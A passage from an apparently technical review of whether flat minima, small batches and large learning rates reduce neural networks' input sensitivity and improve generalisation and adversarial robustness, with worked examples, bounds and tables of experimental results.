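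(1/n) · Σᵢ ‖∇ₓf(xᵢ)‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖² / minᵢ‖xᵢ‖²) · trace(H).

For a single output, the left side is the geometric complexity.

### The scale of the weights

The two-weight network f(x) = b·a·x, trained on the single example x = 1, y = 1, shows how much the factor in front of the trace matters. The first layer is the weight a, and every interpolating network has ab = 1 and therefore a squared slope of 1.

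| a | b | Trace a² + b² | Bound a²(a² + b²) | True squared slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100.01 | 10,001 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100.01 | 1.0001 | 1 |

The last two networks are equally sharp, but the bound is almost exact for one and 10,000 times too large for the other. The flattest network also doesn't have the lowest bound. Since a²b² = 1, the bound equals 1 + a⁴, and the excess a⁴ comes entirely from replacing the first layer's gradient with the gradient for all the weights.

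In this example a large first-layer weight only loosens the bound, but in other networks it can make a flat network sensitive to its inputs. For instance, the network f(x) = b·tanh(ax + c), where tanh is an S-shaped activation function, fits the single training example x = 1, y = 0 when c = −a. The trace is then 2b² and the slope at the training input is ab. With a = 100 and b = 0.1, the trace is only 0.02 but the slope is 10. Flatness therefore limits sensitivity only if something also limits the scale of the first-layer weights.

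The converse fails as well: low sensitivity does not imply a flat minimum, because rescaling can sharpen the minimum without changing the slope.

Ma and Ying argue that SGD keeps the layers of a ReLU network balanced. In the two-weight network, for example, very small gradient steps leave a² − b² unchanged, so training that starts with a and b close together can't end at (10, 0.1). They also measured the spectral norm of W₁ in a fully connected network as it trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. The norm rose from 1.03 at the start to 2.01 after 10,000 steps, 2.26 after 20,000 and 2.27 after 50,000. The squared norm in the bound therefore grew almost fivefold and then levelled off.

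They then trained this network, and the convolutional network VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, with a range of learning rates and batch sizes. The weight gradient and the input gradient, each averaged over the training data, were strongly correlated across the trained networks. Chen and colleagues point out that the inequality does not by itself explain this correlation, because the factor in front of the trace can vary between networks. The inequality gives only an upper bound, and a network can lie far below it.

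The derivation also depends on squared loss, since under cross-entropy a network can be flat just because it is confident. In the earlier one-weight classifier with w = 6.91, the trace is about 0.001, so the right side of the inequality is about 0.048. The squared slope of the logit is 47.7, so the inequality fails by a factor of about 1,000. It still holds for the slope of the probability.

### Using every layer

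A change in the input alters what each layer receives, so one can trade it for a change in the weights of any layer, not only the first. Dherin and colleagues add up these trades in what they call the transfer theorem. For a network with one output,

‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ ‖∇_θ f‖² / (T₁² + T₂² + … ), with Tᵢ = √(1 + ‖hᵢ‖²) / (‖Wᵢ‖·‖hᵢ′‖).

Here hᵢ is the vector that enters layer i, and ‖hᵢ′‖ is the spectral norm of its Jacobian with respect to the network's input. The 1 under the root comes from the layer's biases, the constants its units add to their inputs. By the same argument as before, Tᵢ²·‖∇ₓf‖² is at most the squared norm of the gradient with respect to layer i's weights. Summing over the layers gives the theorem.

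The two-weight network has no biases, so the 1 drops out and T₁ = 1/a and T₂ = 1/b. For a = 10 and b = 0.1, the squared weight gradient is 100.01 and the denominator is 0.01 + 100 = 100.01, so the bound is 1. The bound is also 1 for every other a and b with ab = 1, because rescaling changes the numerator and the denominator in the same proportion.

In deeper networks the bound is usually not exact, and the denominator can shrink during training as the weights grow. Smaller weight gradients then reduce sensitivity only if they fall faster than the denominator. Dherin and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which steers training towards flatter regions. Geometric complexity fell as they strengthened the penalty. It also fell as they raised the learning rate, while test accuracy rose, even though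 every network reached zero training loss. The penalty experiment is more direct evidence because the learning rate affects many things at once, but both experiments cover only one architecture and dataset.

*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) handles rescaling differently. It treats all weight settings related by a function-preserving symmetry as a single point before measuring curvature. In the two-weight network, every pair (a, b) with the same product m becomes the single point m. The loss is then ½(m − 1)², which has curvature 1 regardless of the original pair. Miyagawa proves that this symmetry-free curvature bounds the average squared input gradient at interpolation, as the ordinary trace does in the original inequality.

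The theorem still involves the scale of the weights. It requires one representative from each group of equivalent settings. The bound contains the squared norm of that representative's first layer, and a constant that compares the first layer's gradient with the gradient in the reduced space. In the two-weight network these factors cancel, and the bound is exactly 1. Miyagawa evaluated both factors for two-layer ReLU networks, but the constant is not guaranteed to be small for deep networks. The theory also still requires squared loss.

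### Bounds across the whole network

Chen and colleagues improve the original inequality in two ways. They first replace the smallest input length with an average. If 99 training images have length 10 and one nearly black image has length 0.1, the factor 1/minᵢ‖xᵢ‖² is 100, whereas the average of 1/‖xᵢ‖² is only about 1. Their bound applies to the maximum local sensitivity, which is the steepest slope of the outputs at each training input, averaged over the inputs:

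maximum local sensitivity ≤ ‖W₁‖ · √(average of 1/‖xᵢ‖²) · √trace(H).

They then extend it to every layer by measuring how steeply the final output changes with each layer's input and adding up the results. The corresponding bound includes the weights of all the layers, so it avoids what would be lost by comparing one layer's gradient with the whole network's.

Chen and colleagues trained 100 networks for each of several combinations of architecture and dataset, varying the learning rate, batch size and initial weights. For some combinations, networks with a higher first-layer bound had lower sensitivity. Sensitivity was still positively correlated with sharpness, so the reversal must have come from the factor containing the first-layer weights. The network-wide sensitivity and its bound were positively correlated for every combination.

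The network-wide bound still changes under rescaling. In the two-weight network, it is 2 for a = b = 1, about 100 for a = 10 and b = 0.1, and about 1,000 for a = 0.1 and b = 10. Chen and colleagues show that an existing invariant measure gives a tighter bound. The measure multiplies each layer's spectral norm by the square root of that layer's share of the trace, and sums the results over layers. For the two-weight network, this gives ab + ba = 2 at every rescaling. That equals the sensitivity it bounds, in which each layer's slope is multiplied by the size of that layer's input.

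Another invariant measure, relative flatness, did not correlate significantly with sensitivity, although it had predicted the generalisation gap best in Petzka and colleagues' comparison. The measure covers only one layer at a time.

### From training points to test error

All these inequalities concern slopes at the training inputs. To draw conclusions about new inputs, we need to know how far they are from the training data and how the network behaves in between. Miyagawa gives the simplest version of the argument.

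Suppose that a new input x lies within a distance r of a training input xᵢ, and that the network is exactly linear, up to a constant, over that neighbourhood. In a ReLU network this is true if no unit switches on or off there. Let f* be the true function and s its steepest slope. The network interpolates, so f(xᵢ) = f*(xᵢ), and the error at x is

f(x) − f*(x) = ∇ₓf(xᵢ)·(x − xᵢ) + f*(xᵢ) − f*(x).

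The first term is at most r·‖∇ₓf(xᵢ)‖ and the remaining difference is at most r·s. Since (u + v)² ≤ 2u² + 2v², the squared error is at most 2r²(‖∇ₓf(xᵢ)‖² + s²).

Now assume that such neighbourhoods cover all but a share q of new inputs, and that each holds about the same share of them. If neither function exceeds M in size, the squared error on an uncovered input is at most 4M². Averaging over new inputs gives

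test error ≤ 2r²(G + s²) + 4M²q,

where G is the average squared input gradient at the training points. Flatness enters by bounding G. (If some neighbourhoods hold more than their equal share of new inputs, the first term grows in proportion to the largest share.)

With G, s and M all equal to 1, a radius of 0.1 and 1% of inputs uncovered, the bound is 0.08. With a radius of 1, it exceeds 4, the largest possible squared error, so it is uninformative. The usefulness of the bound therefore depends mostly on how densely the training data cover the test distribution. If the data fill ten dimensions, halving r takes about 1,024 times as many examples. The same dependence on dimension weakened Xu and Mannor's covering argument. Flatness can't remove it, because the term containing s would remain even if the network's slopes were zero.

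Ma and Ying's original theorem has to bound the steepest slope at any training point, because it doesn't assume that the neighbourhoods hold equal shares. An average alone gives only a weak bound, since if the squared slopes of 50,000 examples average 1, one of them could be as high as 50,000. Ma and Ying therefore use a stronger condition on SGD's behaviour near the minimum, which limits the average of higher powers of the weight gradient. If the average of the k-th power of the squared slope is at most 1, no squared slope can exceed n^(1/k), which is 8.7 for k = 5 and 50,000 examples. Their bound has the form n^(1/k)·r² + q·M², up to constants that depend on the learning rate, batch size and weights. Flatness supplies only the case k = 1, so the bound for k > 1 needs this stronger condition.

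Miyagawa tested the simpler bound on small two-layer ReLU networks with four inputs and 25 training examples. Of 32 training runs, 28 reached interpolation, and all 28 of those networks had test error well below the bound. But Miyagawa drew the test inputs from balls of radius 0.15 around the training points, which makes the covering assumption true by construction. The experiment therefore tests the algebra, but it doesn't show whether the assumption holds for real data.

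### Compression or generalisation?

Because the step to test error requires so much coverage, Chen and colleagues conclude that sharpness measures compression rather than generalisation. By compression they mean that the network maps nearby inputs to nearby outputs. In their experiments, sharpness correlated more strongly with measures of compression than with the generalisation gap, and lower sharpness did not always come with better test accuracy.

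Chen and colleagues tracked VGG-11 as it trained on CIFAR-10. Once the network had nearly interpolated the training data, sharpness and the maximum local sensitivity fell together. The researchers also measured the ratio of output volume to input volume for a tiny region of inputs. With a batch size of 32, this ratio kept falling after sharpness had levelled off at about 50,000 steps, so something other than flatness must also compress the outputs. Collapse along a single direction can shrink a volume to almost nothing, which may be why the ratio follows sharpness less closely than the maximum local sensitivity does.

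They argue that the link to generalisation is weaker because a network should ignore some changes to its input and respond to others. A language model searching a long document for a fact should give the same answer if the text contains a typo, but a different answer if the question changes. Flatness limits the response to any small change, so whether it helps depends on how new inputs differ from the training data. This fits the finding that blended images predict the generalisation gap better than Gaussian noise does.

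Chen and colleagues also cite evidence that large learning rates, which tend to lower sharpness, can badly hurt accuracy on data from a different source. This is weaker support, because a network could do better on new data from the same source and still do worse elsewhere.

### Large steps and smooth functions

For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, we can describe directly which functions a flat minimum can represent, starting from the step size of gradient descent. On the parabola ½λw², gradient descent with step size η replaces w with (1 − ηλ)w. If ηλ is greater than 2, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away. The same limit applies near a general minimum along the direction of greatest curvature, so gradient descent can settle only where the largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most 2/η. Such a minimum is called stable for that step size, and larger steps require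 flatter minima.

Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, build on a result that Mulayoff and colleagues had proved in 2021 for networks with a single input. If such a network interpolates its data at a minimum that is stable under squared loss, then

∫ |f″(x)|·g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2.

The function f is made of straight pieces, so f″ is zero except at the kinks where they meet. The integral therefore adds up the changes in slope at the kinks, each multiplied by a weight g that depends only on the training data. Raising the step size from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the limit on this sum from 99.5 to 9.5. In terms of flatness, the limit is (λ − 1)/2 at a minimum whose largest eigenvalue is λ.

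Unlike Ma and Ying's inequality, this one has no factor for the scale of the weights. It limits the kinks of the function itself, which rescaling doesn't change. However, it limits changes in slope, not the slope itself, so a straight line satisfies it however steep it is. In practice the labels restrict the slope. An interpolating function has to pass through every training point, and if its kinks are small, its slope can't differ much from the average slope between neighbouring points.

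Nacson and colleagues extend the result to many inputs. A ReLU unit is off on one side of a flat boundary in input space and on, with a constant slope, on the other. Write the network as a sum of units aᵢ·ReLU(vᵢ·x − bᵢ), with each direction vᵢ scaled to length one, so that |aᵢ| is the change in slope at the boundary. The condition becomes

Σᵢ |aᵢ|·g(vᵢ, bᵢ) ≤ 1/η − 1/2.

The value of g is the smaller of two numbers, one for the side of the boundary where the unit is on and one for the side where it is off. Each number is the product of the square of the fraction of training inputs on that side, their average distance from the boundary, and a factor that depends on their average position. Usually, g is largest when the boundary passes through the middle of the data and shrinks as the boundary moves towards the edge.

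The fading is severe even in one dimension. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the formula gives g = 0.14 at 0 and 0.00017 at 0.9. With a step size of 0.1, a kink at 0 can change the slope by at most 68, but a kink at 0.9 can change it by up to about 55,000. A unit that switches on at 0.9 responds to only 5% of the data, and only weakly, so changing its weights hardly affects the training loss. It therefore adds little curvature even if its weights are large, like the steep tanh unit above.

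On MNIST, Nacson and colleagues found that the bound was tight and predicted well how generalisation depends on step size. They also proved that requiring stability limits which functions a network with one hidden layer can approximate. Without this requirement, such networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, but some of these approximations are unstable for every positive step size. They give an example of a function that no stable network with one hidden layer can approximate well, although a network with two hidden layers can represent it at a stable minimum. Stable networks with one hidden layer can still approximate sufficiently smooth functions well.

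### Neural shattering

In one dimension the data have only two edges, so the weak control there affects a small part of the input space. In high dimensions most of the space is near the edge. The outer tenth of the radius accounts for 19% of a disc's area but 99.997% of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) shows how this affects the guarantee for two-layer ReLU networks, without assuming that they interpolate.

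They prove that stable minima do generalise, in that the generalisation gap goes to zero as the number of examples n grows. But with d input dimensions, their upper bound on the gap shrinks only as n^(−1/(2d+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples for d = 1 and about 4 million times as many for d = 10.

Because a poor upper bound could just reflect a weak proof, Liang and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For the hardest functions of this kind, neither the gap nor the squared error can shrink faster than n^(−2/(d+1)) when d is greater than 1. Halving the error then takes at least 45 times as many examples for d = 10, and more than 10¹⁵ times as many for d = 100. For networks with small weights, such as those trained with weight decay, the number of examples needed does not grow exponentially with d in this way.

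The hard functions consist of units that are active only near the boundary of the data. A high-dimensional ball has exponentially many separate caps near its surface, and the training examples are spread thinly among them, so it is easy to find a direction in which a unit responds to only a few examples. Such a unit can fit those examples with large weights while adding little curvature. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering, because the units break the dataset into small pieces.

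It also occurs in training. In one of their simulations, gradient descent with a large learning rate produced units that had large weights and rarely switched on, and the mean squared error was about 1.105. Adding a penalty on the size of the weights prevented this and reduced the error to about 0.055. The flat solution failed because nothing controlled the scale of its weights, and the first-layer inequality needed that control too.

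Real images don't fill a ball evenly, so these rates don't apply directly to image classifiers. But the theorem does rule out a general guarantee that stability alone makes two-layer networks perform well with a practical number of examples.

A stronger requirement on flatness can give a better guarantee. *Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) considers only interpolating networks whose Hessian trace is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. The networks have two layers and must learn a function that depends on a few directions in Gaussian data, with as many examples as input dimensions. Some networks fit the data with first-layer weights that point in the wrong directions, so they predict badly on new inputs. Rescaling can flatten these networks, but for ReLU their trace stays larger than the minimum by a factor of order √n, where n is the number of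 examples. For 10,000 examples, √n is 100.

The flattest interpolating networks provably generalise when the labels contain little noise and the network can closely approximate the true function. Researchers have also built counterexamples in which some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, but these restrict the inputs to a few discrete values, such as coordinates of plus or minus one. Neither result implies that ordinary training reaches the flattest networks, because gradient descent only needs to satisfy the 2/η condition to settle.

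## Does a smaller batch size give flatter and more robust networks?

Full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step, can settle only at minima whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most 2/η, where η is the learning rate. SGD with small batches has a stricter limit, so in theory it should end at flatter minima, and experiments that change only the batch size mostly support this. But large batches can match the test accuracy of small ones if training is longer and better tuned. The main evidence on how batch size affects adversarial robustness also comes from a weak attack.

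### Why small batches rule out some minima

Take a model with one weight w and two training examples. The loss on the first example is always zero and the loss on the second is cw², so the two curvatures are 0 and 2c. The average loss is ½cw², which has curvature c and a minimum at w = 0.

By the 2/η limit, full-batch gradient descent is stable here if ηc is below 2. With batches of one, half of the steps on average use the first example and leave w unchanged. The other half use the second example and multiply w by 1 − 2ηc. Each step therefore multiplies the expected value of w² by

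½ + ½(1 − 2ηc)² = 1 − 2ηc + 2η²c²,

which is below 1 only if ηc is below 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, full-batch descent can settle at this minimum if its curvature is below 20, but SGD with batches of one needs a curvature below 10.

For batches of B examples drawn with replacement, the same calculation gives the limit ηc < 2B/(B + 1). The upper bound is 1 for B = 1, 1.33 for B = 2 and 1.82 for B = 10. Raising the learning rate and shrinking the batch both lower the largest curvature at which training can settle.

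The effect of batch size depends on how unevenly the curvature is spread over the examples. If both examples had curvature c, every batch would give the same step and the batch size would make no difference. If one example out of 100 had all the curvature, batches of one would require ηc to be below 0.02, while the full-batch limit would still be 2. Ma and Ying build on an earlier result that SGD selects minima with both low sharpness and low "non-uniformity", which roughly measures this unevenness. The units responsible for neural shattering respond to only a few examples, so they produce very uneven curvature. Small batches should therefore make minima with such units unstable at learning rates where full-batch descent can still settle in them.

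### Where the sharpness settles

In full-batch training, the sharpness usually rises until it reaches the stability limit, 2/η, and then hovers there while the loss keeps falling unevenly. This pattern is known as the edge of stability. With small batches, the sharpness levels off below 2/η, at a lower value for smaller batches.

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain the difference by tracking x, the displacement of the weights along the direction of greatest curvature, and y, the difference between the sharpness and 2/η. Ordinary progress on the loss raises the sharpness by ηα per step, where α depends on the loss surface. Oscillation along the sharp direction lowers it by ½ηβx², where β depends on the third derivatives of the loss. The two effects cancel when x² averages 2α/β.

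Meanwhile, each step multiplies x by −(1 + ηy) and adds gradient noise of variance η²σ². For the average of x² to stay constant, we need

(1 + ηy)² · x² + η²σ² = x².

Without noise, y = 0 and the sharpness sits at 2/η. With noise, y has to be negative so that the multiplication shrinks x² by as much as the noise enlarges it. Substituting 2α/β for x² and dropping the small term in y² gives

y = −ηβσ² / (4α).

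The variance σ² is roughly inversely proportional to the batch size, so reducing the batch size from 1,000 to 100 should make the gap about ten times as wide if α and β stay the same. Liao and colleagues report that the predicted gaps matched the measured ones for fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNets on CIFAR-10.

Andreyev and Beneventano found in 2025 that the quantity that reaches 2/η in SGD is the average curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's gradient. In the two-example model with batches of one, the only batch with a gradient has curvature 2c. Setting 2c equal to 2/η gives ηc = 1, the same limit as before.

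### The original experiments

*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) made prominent the idea that small batches generalise better because they lead to flat minima. Keskar and colleagues trained each of six networks five times with batches of 256 and five times with batches of a tenth of the training set, until the loss stopped improving. They used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in training loss, expressed as a percentage of one plus the loss, when each weight w can change by up to 0.001·(|w| + 1).

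| Data and network | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| TIMIT (speech), fully connected | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| CIFAR-10, shallow convolutional | 80.04% | 77.26% | 29 | 707 |
| CIFAR-10, deep convolutional | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
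| CIFAR-100, shallow convolutional | 49.58% | 46.45% | 30 | 259 |
| CIFAR-100, deep convolutional | 63.08% | 57.81% | 13 | 422 |

The large batch gave a sharper minimum and lower test accuracy every time. The sizes of the two effects do not match, though. On MNIST the sharpness rose about 170-fold and accuracy fell by 0.2 points, while for the shallow CIFAR-100 network a ninefold rise came with a loss of 3.1 points. (Part of the reason may be that MNIST is so easy that accuracy has little room to fall.)

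Keskar and colleagues suggest that gradient noise pushes the weights out of sharp basins, and that large batches have too little noise to do so. In their shallow CIFAR-10 network, accuracy dropped once the batch size passed about 500. Data augmentation and adversarial training (training on deliberately perturbed inputs) both narrowed the accuracy gap between large-batch and small-batch training, but the large-batch minima remained relatively sharp, so flatness cannot be the whole explanation.

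Rescaling can distort this sharpness measure because most weights are much smaller than one, so the permitted change is nearly the same for all of them. The network's confidence can also distort it. A batch of a tenth of the data allows only ten updates per pass through the training set, compared with about 195 for batches of 256 on CIFAR-10. Large-batch and small-batch training therefore differed in the number of steps as well as in the noise.

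### Batch size and input sensitivity

In Novak and colleagues' paired comparison, networks trained with small batches had a lower Jacobian norm, but batch size wasn't the only difference. The full-batch networks trained for at most 2,684 iterations with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from earlier gradients to choose its steps. The mini-batch networks trained for up to 524,288 steps with SGD, Adam or similar methods. The difference in optimiser or number of steps could also have lowered the norm.

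Ma and Ying varied the learning rate with the batch size fixed at 20, and varied the batch size with the learning rate fixed at 0.1. The weight gradients and input gradients, which they had found to be correlated, both tended to be smaller when the learning rate was high or the batch size was small.

Dherin and colleagues found the same pattern for geometric complexity, which higher confidence alone cannot lower. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using plain SGD with a constant learning rate and no momentum or data augmentation. All the networks reached zero training loss, and smaller batches gave lower geometric complexity and higher test accuracy. Of these comparisons, this one best supports the view that small batches improve generalisation and reduce input sensitivity together.

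In their explanation, gradient descent approximately follows the slope of a modified loss because its steps have finite size. The modified loss is the original loss plus a penalty of η/4 times the original's squared gradient, where η is the learning rate. With mini-batches, the penalty uses the average of the squared gradients of the individual batches. In the two-example model, the full-batch gradient is cw, with square c²w². Batches of one have gradients of 0 and 2cw, whose squares average 2c²w², so the penalty doubles. A higher learning rate also increases it. By the transfer theorem, penalising the gradients with respect to the weights should also reduce those with respect to the inputs, unless the weights grow too much.

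### Flatness and adversarial robustness move together

Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, measured sharpness, test accuracy and robustness on the same networks. They varied only the batch size and trained until the loss was 0.001 or lower. They attacked the trained networks with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every input value by a fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss. The table shows the results for C1, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, with an attack of size 0.02. The last column is the length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, averaged over the test images.

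| Batch size | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Clean test accuracy | Test accuracy under attack | Test input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.64 | 77.68% | 30.38% | 20.41 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 76.77% | 31.23% | 23.55 |
| 64 | 0.77 | 77.32% | 32.59% | 21.47 |
| 128 | 1.33 | 78.84% | 25.20% | 13.98 |
| 256 | 3.34 | 78.54% | 19.99% | 14.08 |
| 512 | 16.88 | 79.25% | 12.94% | 10.42 |
| 1,024 | 51.67 | 78.50% | 8.40% | 13.33 |
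| 2,048 | 80.18 | 77.31% | 3.77% | 18.08 |

From the smallest batch size to the largest, sharpness rose 125-fold and accuracy under attack fell by almost 27 points, with nearly all of that drop above a batch size of 64. Clean accuracy stayed between 76.8% and 79.3% and was highest at 512, where the minimum was already much sharper than at 16. In this network, flatness was associated with adversarial robustness but not with generalisation.

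A smaller test input gradient did not accompany greater robustness either. At a batch size of 512, both the gradient and accuracy under attack were less than half their values at 32. In a second CIFAR-10 network, C2, increasing the batch size from 256 to 2,048 reduced the gradient from 41.95 to 17.94 and accuracy under attack from 38% to 16%.

Yao and colleagues suggest that the decision boundaries of large-batch networks may be less stable. The choice of gradient probably matters too. By the chain rule, the input gradient of cross-entropy is the logit Jacobian weighted by the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. That difference is almost zero when the network confidently classifies an image correctly, and large when it confidently misclassifies one. In C1, the average gradient was at most 0.06 on the training images, all of which the network had fitted, and at least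 10 on the test images. The test average therefore mostly reflects the fifth or so of the images that were already misclassified, whereas an attack lowers accuracy by changing predictions on the others. So the result doesn't contradict Dherin and colleagues' finding that small batches reduce the slope of the logits.

The attack is weak because it takes only one step. Yao and colleagues saw no difference with a ten-step version in their batch-size comparisons, but on another of their CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy was 15.25% under the one-step attack and 4.46% under the ten-step attack. A stronger attack might bring the small-batch networks' accuracy close to zero too, removing much of the difference. A very confident network can also look robust because the gradient that guides the attack becomes too small to compute accurately. All the networks had a training loss of 0.001 or lower, but some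 could have been far below that and so more confident than others.

Results on other datasets show the same trend. On MNIST, increasing the batch size from 64 to 2,048 raised the largest eigenvalue from 0.49 to 44.3 and lowered accuracy under an attack of size 0.2 from 53% to 19%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, accuracy under an attack of size 0.02 was 34.5% at a batch size of 64 and 28.4% at 256. Batch sizes of 256 and 512 have the same reported clean accuracy, largest eigenvalues and test accuracy under attack, and only the attack results on training images differ slightly. Separate training runs would very rarely agree so closely, so these rows are probably not independent evidence.

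Yao and colleagues themselves warn that the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights isn't necessarily linked to robustness. For a linear model with loss (θx − y)², the curvature is proportional to x² with respect to the weight θ, and to θ² with respect to the input x. The curvature with respect to θ doesn't depend on θ, so it can't be used to measure how sensitive the model is to its input.

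### Longer training closes most of the accuracy gap

*Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry, 2017) argues that large batches generalise worse mainly because they allow fewer updates. The paper compares batches of 4,096 with batches of 128 or 256 and changes the large-batch training in three stages.

They first multiplied the learning rate by the square root of the factor by which the batch size increased. The variance of an SGD step is roughly proportional to η²/B, where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size, so this keeps the noise in each step the same. Next they adjusted batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance over the batch. They computed these statistics over groups of 128 images even when the batch was larger. Finally, they trained the large-batch network for as many updates as the small-batch one,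 which takes 32 times as many epochs when the batch is 32 times as large.

For ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.83% with small batches and 86.10% with large ones. The higher learning rate raised the large-batch accuracy to 89.30%, the change to batch normalisation then raised it to 90.50%, and the extra updates raised it to 93.07%. With all three changes, large batches matched or beat small ones in five of the six networks compared, and were 0.13 points behind in the sixth.

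Hoffer and colleagues still give flat minima a role. They found that the distance of the weights from their starting point grows with the logarithm of the number of updates, and suggest that the weights must move far to reach a flat minimum. However, they compared the networks' accuracy, so their results don't establish that the retuned large-batch networks were flatter or would resist the attacks in Yao and colleagues' experiments.

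Retuning the learning rate can also fail. Yao and colleagues multiplied it by the same factor as the batch size, a rule that had worked on the much larger ImageNet dataset. C1's accuracy with batches of 10,000 fell from 75.6% to 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

### Full-batch training with an explicit penalty

Hoffer and colleagues' large batches were still random samples. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) removed the sampling by computing every gradient from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. ResNet-18 reached 95.70% accuracy with SGD and batches of 128, but only 75.42% when they switched to full batches without changing the other settings.

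Both runs lasted 300 epochs, so SGD made 117,000 updates and full-batch descent made 300. Training for 3,000 epochs, with a gentler learning-rate schedule, raised full-batch accuracy to 87.36%. Limiting the length of each gradient, which prevents very large steps when training becomes unstable, raised it to 93.85%. Geiping and colleagues then added the penalty that mini-batches apply implicitly. They divided the training set into fixed blocks of 32 images and penalised the average squared gradient of the blocks. This penalty and a higher learning rate raised accuracy to 95.68%, level with SGD.

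Adding the penalty to SGD made little difference (95.81%), as one would expect if small batches already have the same effect. Adding simple random noise to the full-batch gradient worked much less well, giving 61% or 79% depending on the type of noise. Mini-batch training therefore seems to help because it is biased against large gradients on small groups of examples, and this bias doesn't require randomness. The group size still matters, since blocks of 128 gave slightly lower accuracy than blocks of 32.

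The 95.68% run still used random shifts and flips of the images. When Geiping and colleagues replaced these with a fixed set of ten altered copies of each image, full-batch training reached 95.11% and SGD reached 95.20%. Without any augmentation, full-batch training reached 89.17% and retuned SGD reached 90.07%.

Geiping and colleagues plotted the loss along a random direction in weight space. Unmodified full-batch descent gave a visibly sharper minimum than SGD, while the modified version, which recovered the lost accuracy, gave one about as flat as SGD's. These plots are much rougher evidence than Hessian eigenvalues, but they are consistent with the idea that flatness helps generalisation. The experiments refute the stronger claim that only small batches can produce flat minima.

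### Recent results

Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, extend the stability argument to SAM. Under simplifying assumptions and squared loss, they prove that SAM can be stable at an interpolating minimum only if the largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most

∛(bΓ / (2ρη²)),

where b is the batch size, ρ is SAM's perturbation distance, and Γ bounds the length of the gradient. If the other quantities stay the same, halving the batch size lowers this limit by 21% and doubling the learning rate lowers it by 37%.

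They trained 900 networks on CIFAR-100, covering two architectures, five batch sizes, five learning rates and 18 values of ρ. The largest eigenvalue tended to be smaller in networks trained with a larger ρ, for all 50 combinations of architecture, batch size and learning rate. This tests the role of ρ in the bound, but not the role of the batch size.

When Deng and Pang pooled all the settings, the factor ∛(b / (2ρη²)) had a rank correlation of about +0.9 with the best test accuracy in both architectures. Settings that allow sharper minima therefore tended to give higher accuracy, the opposite of what one would expect if flatter were always better. However, the comparison changes three settings at once, and an overly large ρ can itself reduce accuracy. The factor is also only part of an upper limit on sharpness, and a network's actual sharpness can be well below that limit. Even so, the result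 makes it hard to justify choosing the batch size and learning rate simply to minimise the limit.

For language models, the argument for small batches is about efficiency. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) reports that even SGD without momentum becomes competitive when the batches are very small. It suggests this is because language models usually stop training far from convergence, since the same computation would achieve more with a larger model and less data. If the noise is small compared with the gradient, a small batch gives nearly the same direction as a large one for much less computation. The paper recommends the smallest batch that keeps the hardware working at full speed. The stability argument concerns training that settles near a minimum, so it doesn't directly apply here, and the success of small batches in language models is not evidence that they lead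 to flat minima.

The effect of batch size also depends on the optimiser's settings. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2026) examines β₁, which controls how far back Adam averages past gradients. For Transformer-XL, a language model, trained on the small text collection WikiText-2, the effect of β₁ on the best validation score largely reversed as the batch size grew. A value of β₁ that helps at one batch size can therefore hurt at another, so an experiment that changes the batch size while keeping β₁ fixed may partly measure how well that value suits each batch size.

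## What does training on random or noisy labels do to flatness and robustness?

Replacing every training label with a random one reduces test accuracy to chance, even though the images, the network and the optimiser stay the same. By comparison, changing the batch size usually moves test accuracy by a few percentage points.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and again with a random class for each image. The table shows their results without data augmentation or weight decay. All five networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. (Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, used here in small versions.)

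| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| AlexNet | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

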